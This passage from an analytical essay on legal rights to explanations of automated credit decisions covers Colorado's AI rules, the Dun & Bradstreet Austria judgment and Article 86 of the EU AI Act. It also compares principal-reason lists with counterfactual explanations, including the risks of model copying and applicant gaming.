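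The Act does not require a counterfactual, and it leaves much of the notice's content to the attorney general's rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, required specific principal reasons. One example of a sufficiently specific reason was that a refusal rested on the applicant's credit score and length of employment. This names two features but does not say how much they must change, or whether both must. The draft also required companies that relied on a risk score to disclose it. Under that provision, the loan applicant would learn that their score was 4, but not that they needed 10.

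The department revised the draft in October and has since adopted rules, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026). The rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

The letter that credit applicants receive may change little, because a lender does not have to send a second notice if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements. Applicants probably gain more from correction and human review, though correcting one record may not be enough when a decision depends on several. At the second lender described earlier, an applicant with savings of 2 would still be refused after getting a mistaken missed payment removed. A human reviewer could notice that the applicant was now close to approval and ask about savings held elsewhere.

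### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

The European Union's highest court has gone further towards counterfactual explanations than any of these American rules. Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. She asked the firm that made the assessment how it had reached that rating. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that phrase meant.

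On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have led to a different result.

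This closely describes a counterfactual explanation, but it is a suggestion to a national court, not a general duty. It also does not settle how many features should vary. The hypothetical lender could list the three single changes that would each have brought approval, even though the applicant cannot make any of them within the year. It could equally describe a combination, since "personal data" can cover several features at once.

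The Court's reasoning also gives little support to a right to be told a combination of changes that a person could make to get a different decision. The Court linked the explanation mainly to the person's rights to express a view and contest an automated decision. For those purposes, the most useful counterfactual may be one that alters a feature nobody can change, as with the law student whose predicted grade depended on race.

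### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also lets people affected by certain high-risk systems ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rules on automated decisions, the article does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other Union law does not provide the same right.

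The phrase "main elements" seems closer to principal reasons than to a plan for recourse, and the article mentions neither target values nor alternative outcomes. A lender could probably comply by giving a short list of reasons, although a court might interpret the article in light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

The Act as adopted in 2024 makes Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but the postponed chapter contains the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. If that rule were postponed and Article 86 were not, applicants' right to an explanation would apply before the definition that determines its scope, and lenders could dispute whether they owed an explanation in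 the meantime.

### What both kinds of explanation assume

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* against treating counterfactuals as a simple improvement on the American list of principal reasons. Both kinds of explanation disclose a few features and withhold the rest, and someone has to decide which ones to disclose. Both can go wrong by assuming that features correspond to actions and that the model will stay the same, and in four other ways.

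- The lender may use the spread of values in its data to decide which changes are comparable, although this does not measure how hard they are for a particular person.
- A change can matter outside the decision. Extra working hours might win the loan applicant approval and cost them a housing benefit.
- More of a good thing may not always help. This is a greater danger for a list, because it gives no amounts, but someone who overshoots a counterfactual's target can also be refused.
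- The outcome may not be a simple yes or no. An applicant who reaches a score of exactly 10 might get the loan at a high interest rate.

Combinations make the first two problems worse, since the lender has to compare more kinds of change and each may have effects elsewhere. Barocas and colleagues also describe a paradox in which explanations are meant to respect a person's freedom to choose, but a lender can only tailor them by learning more about the person's life or guessing what is good for that person. Choosing which features to highlight also gives the lender power, which it could use to favour the plan that earns it the most.

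### Disclosure and gaming

More options would reduce that power, but they would also reveal more of the model. For a weighted sum, a few exact combinations are enough to reveal the whole rule. Suppose the invented lender sends the applicant its three plans with two changes each:

- income +6 and savings +6
- income +6 and debt −3
- savings +6 and debt −3

A reader who knows that each plan only just reaches the threshold can infer that all three are worth the same number of points. Income and savings therefore count equally, and a thousand dollars of debt counts twice as much as a thousand of either. Together with the applicant's own data, these weights give the complete rule for approval, so a competitor could learn the whole classifier from one letter. A ranked list would reveal only the order of the reasons.

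Real models have more features and often curved boundaries, so copying one takes many more answers. Lenders can also round the target values or add a safety margin, which hides the exact boundary and makes the advice more reliable. A single plan reveals much less about the model than a flipset does. The risk of copying is therefore a good reason for lenders to limit how many exact plans they send, but a weak reason to send none.

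Gaming is a different worry because a single plan may be enough to enable it. But whether a trick such as borrowing savings from a relative works depends mainly on what the lender measures and checks. A plan based on repaid debt or verified earnings is harder to fake, and an applicant who carries it out may have become a better risk. A vague list does not stop people with good advisers from finding the tricks, and it hides the honest routes from everyone else.

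Colorado lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice instead required a firm that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Neither approach would force a lender to publish its model, but the European one lets the regulator or court check whether a plain counterfactual would reveal much.

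### What the duty to give reasons is for

When Congress created the duty in 1976, it expected reasons to have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit", according to legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Refused applicants would learn where their credit status was deficient, for example because they had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs or were already financially overextended. Each of these is a single factor that most people can understand without knowing any amounts, and the first two improve with time alone.

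Cheon and colleagues object that a list of reasons fails one purpose of the duty to explain if the person cannot use it to reverse the decision. The objection is strong for an applicant who must change several features together. This person can improve one listed feature as far as possible, be refused again, and reasonably conclude that the list was wrong, even though every reason on it was accurate and the lender complied with Regulation B both times.

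The list of reasons is still useful. Accurate reasons can reveal an error or a suspicious factor, and the Act's first aim is to prevent discrimination. They can also help someone adapt when a plan does not suit their circumstances, as they did in the internship experiments. The list should therefore be kept and added to, and the addition could be short. It could give one combination of changes the applicant can probably make, with the amounts, and state plainly that both changes are necessary.
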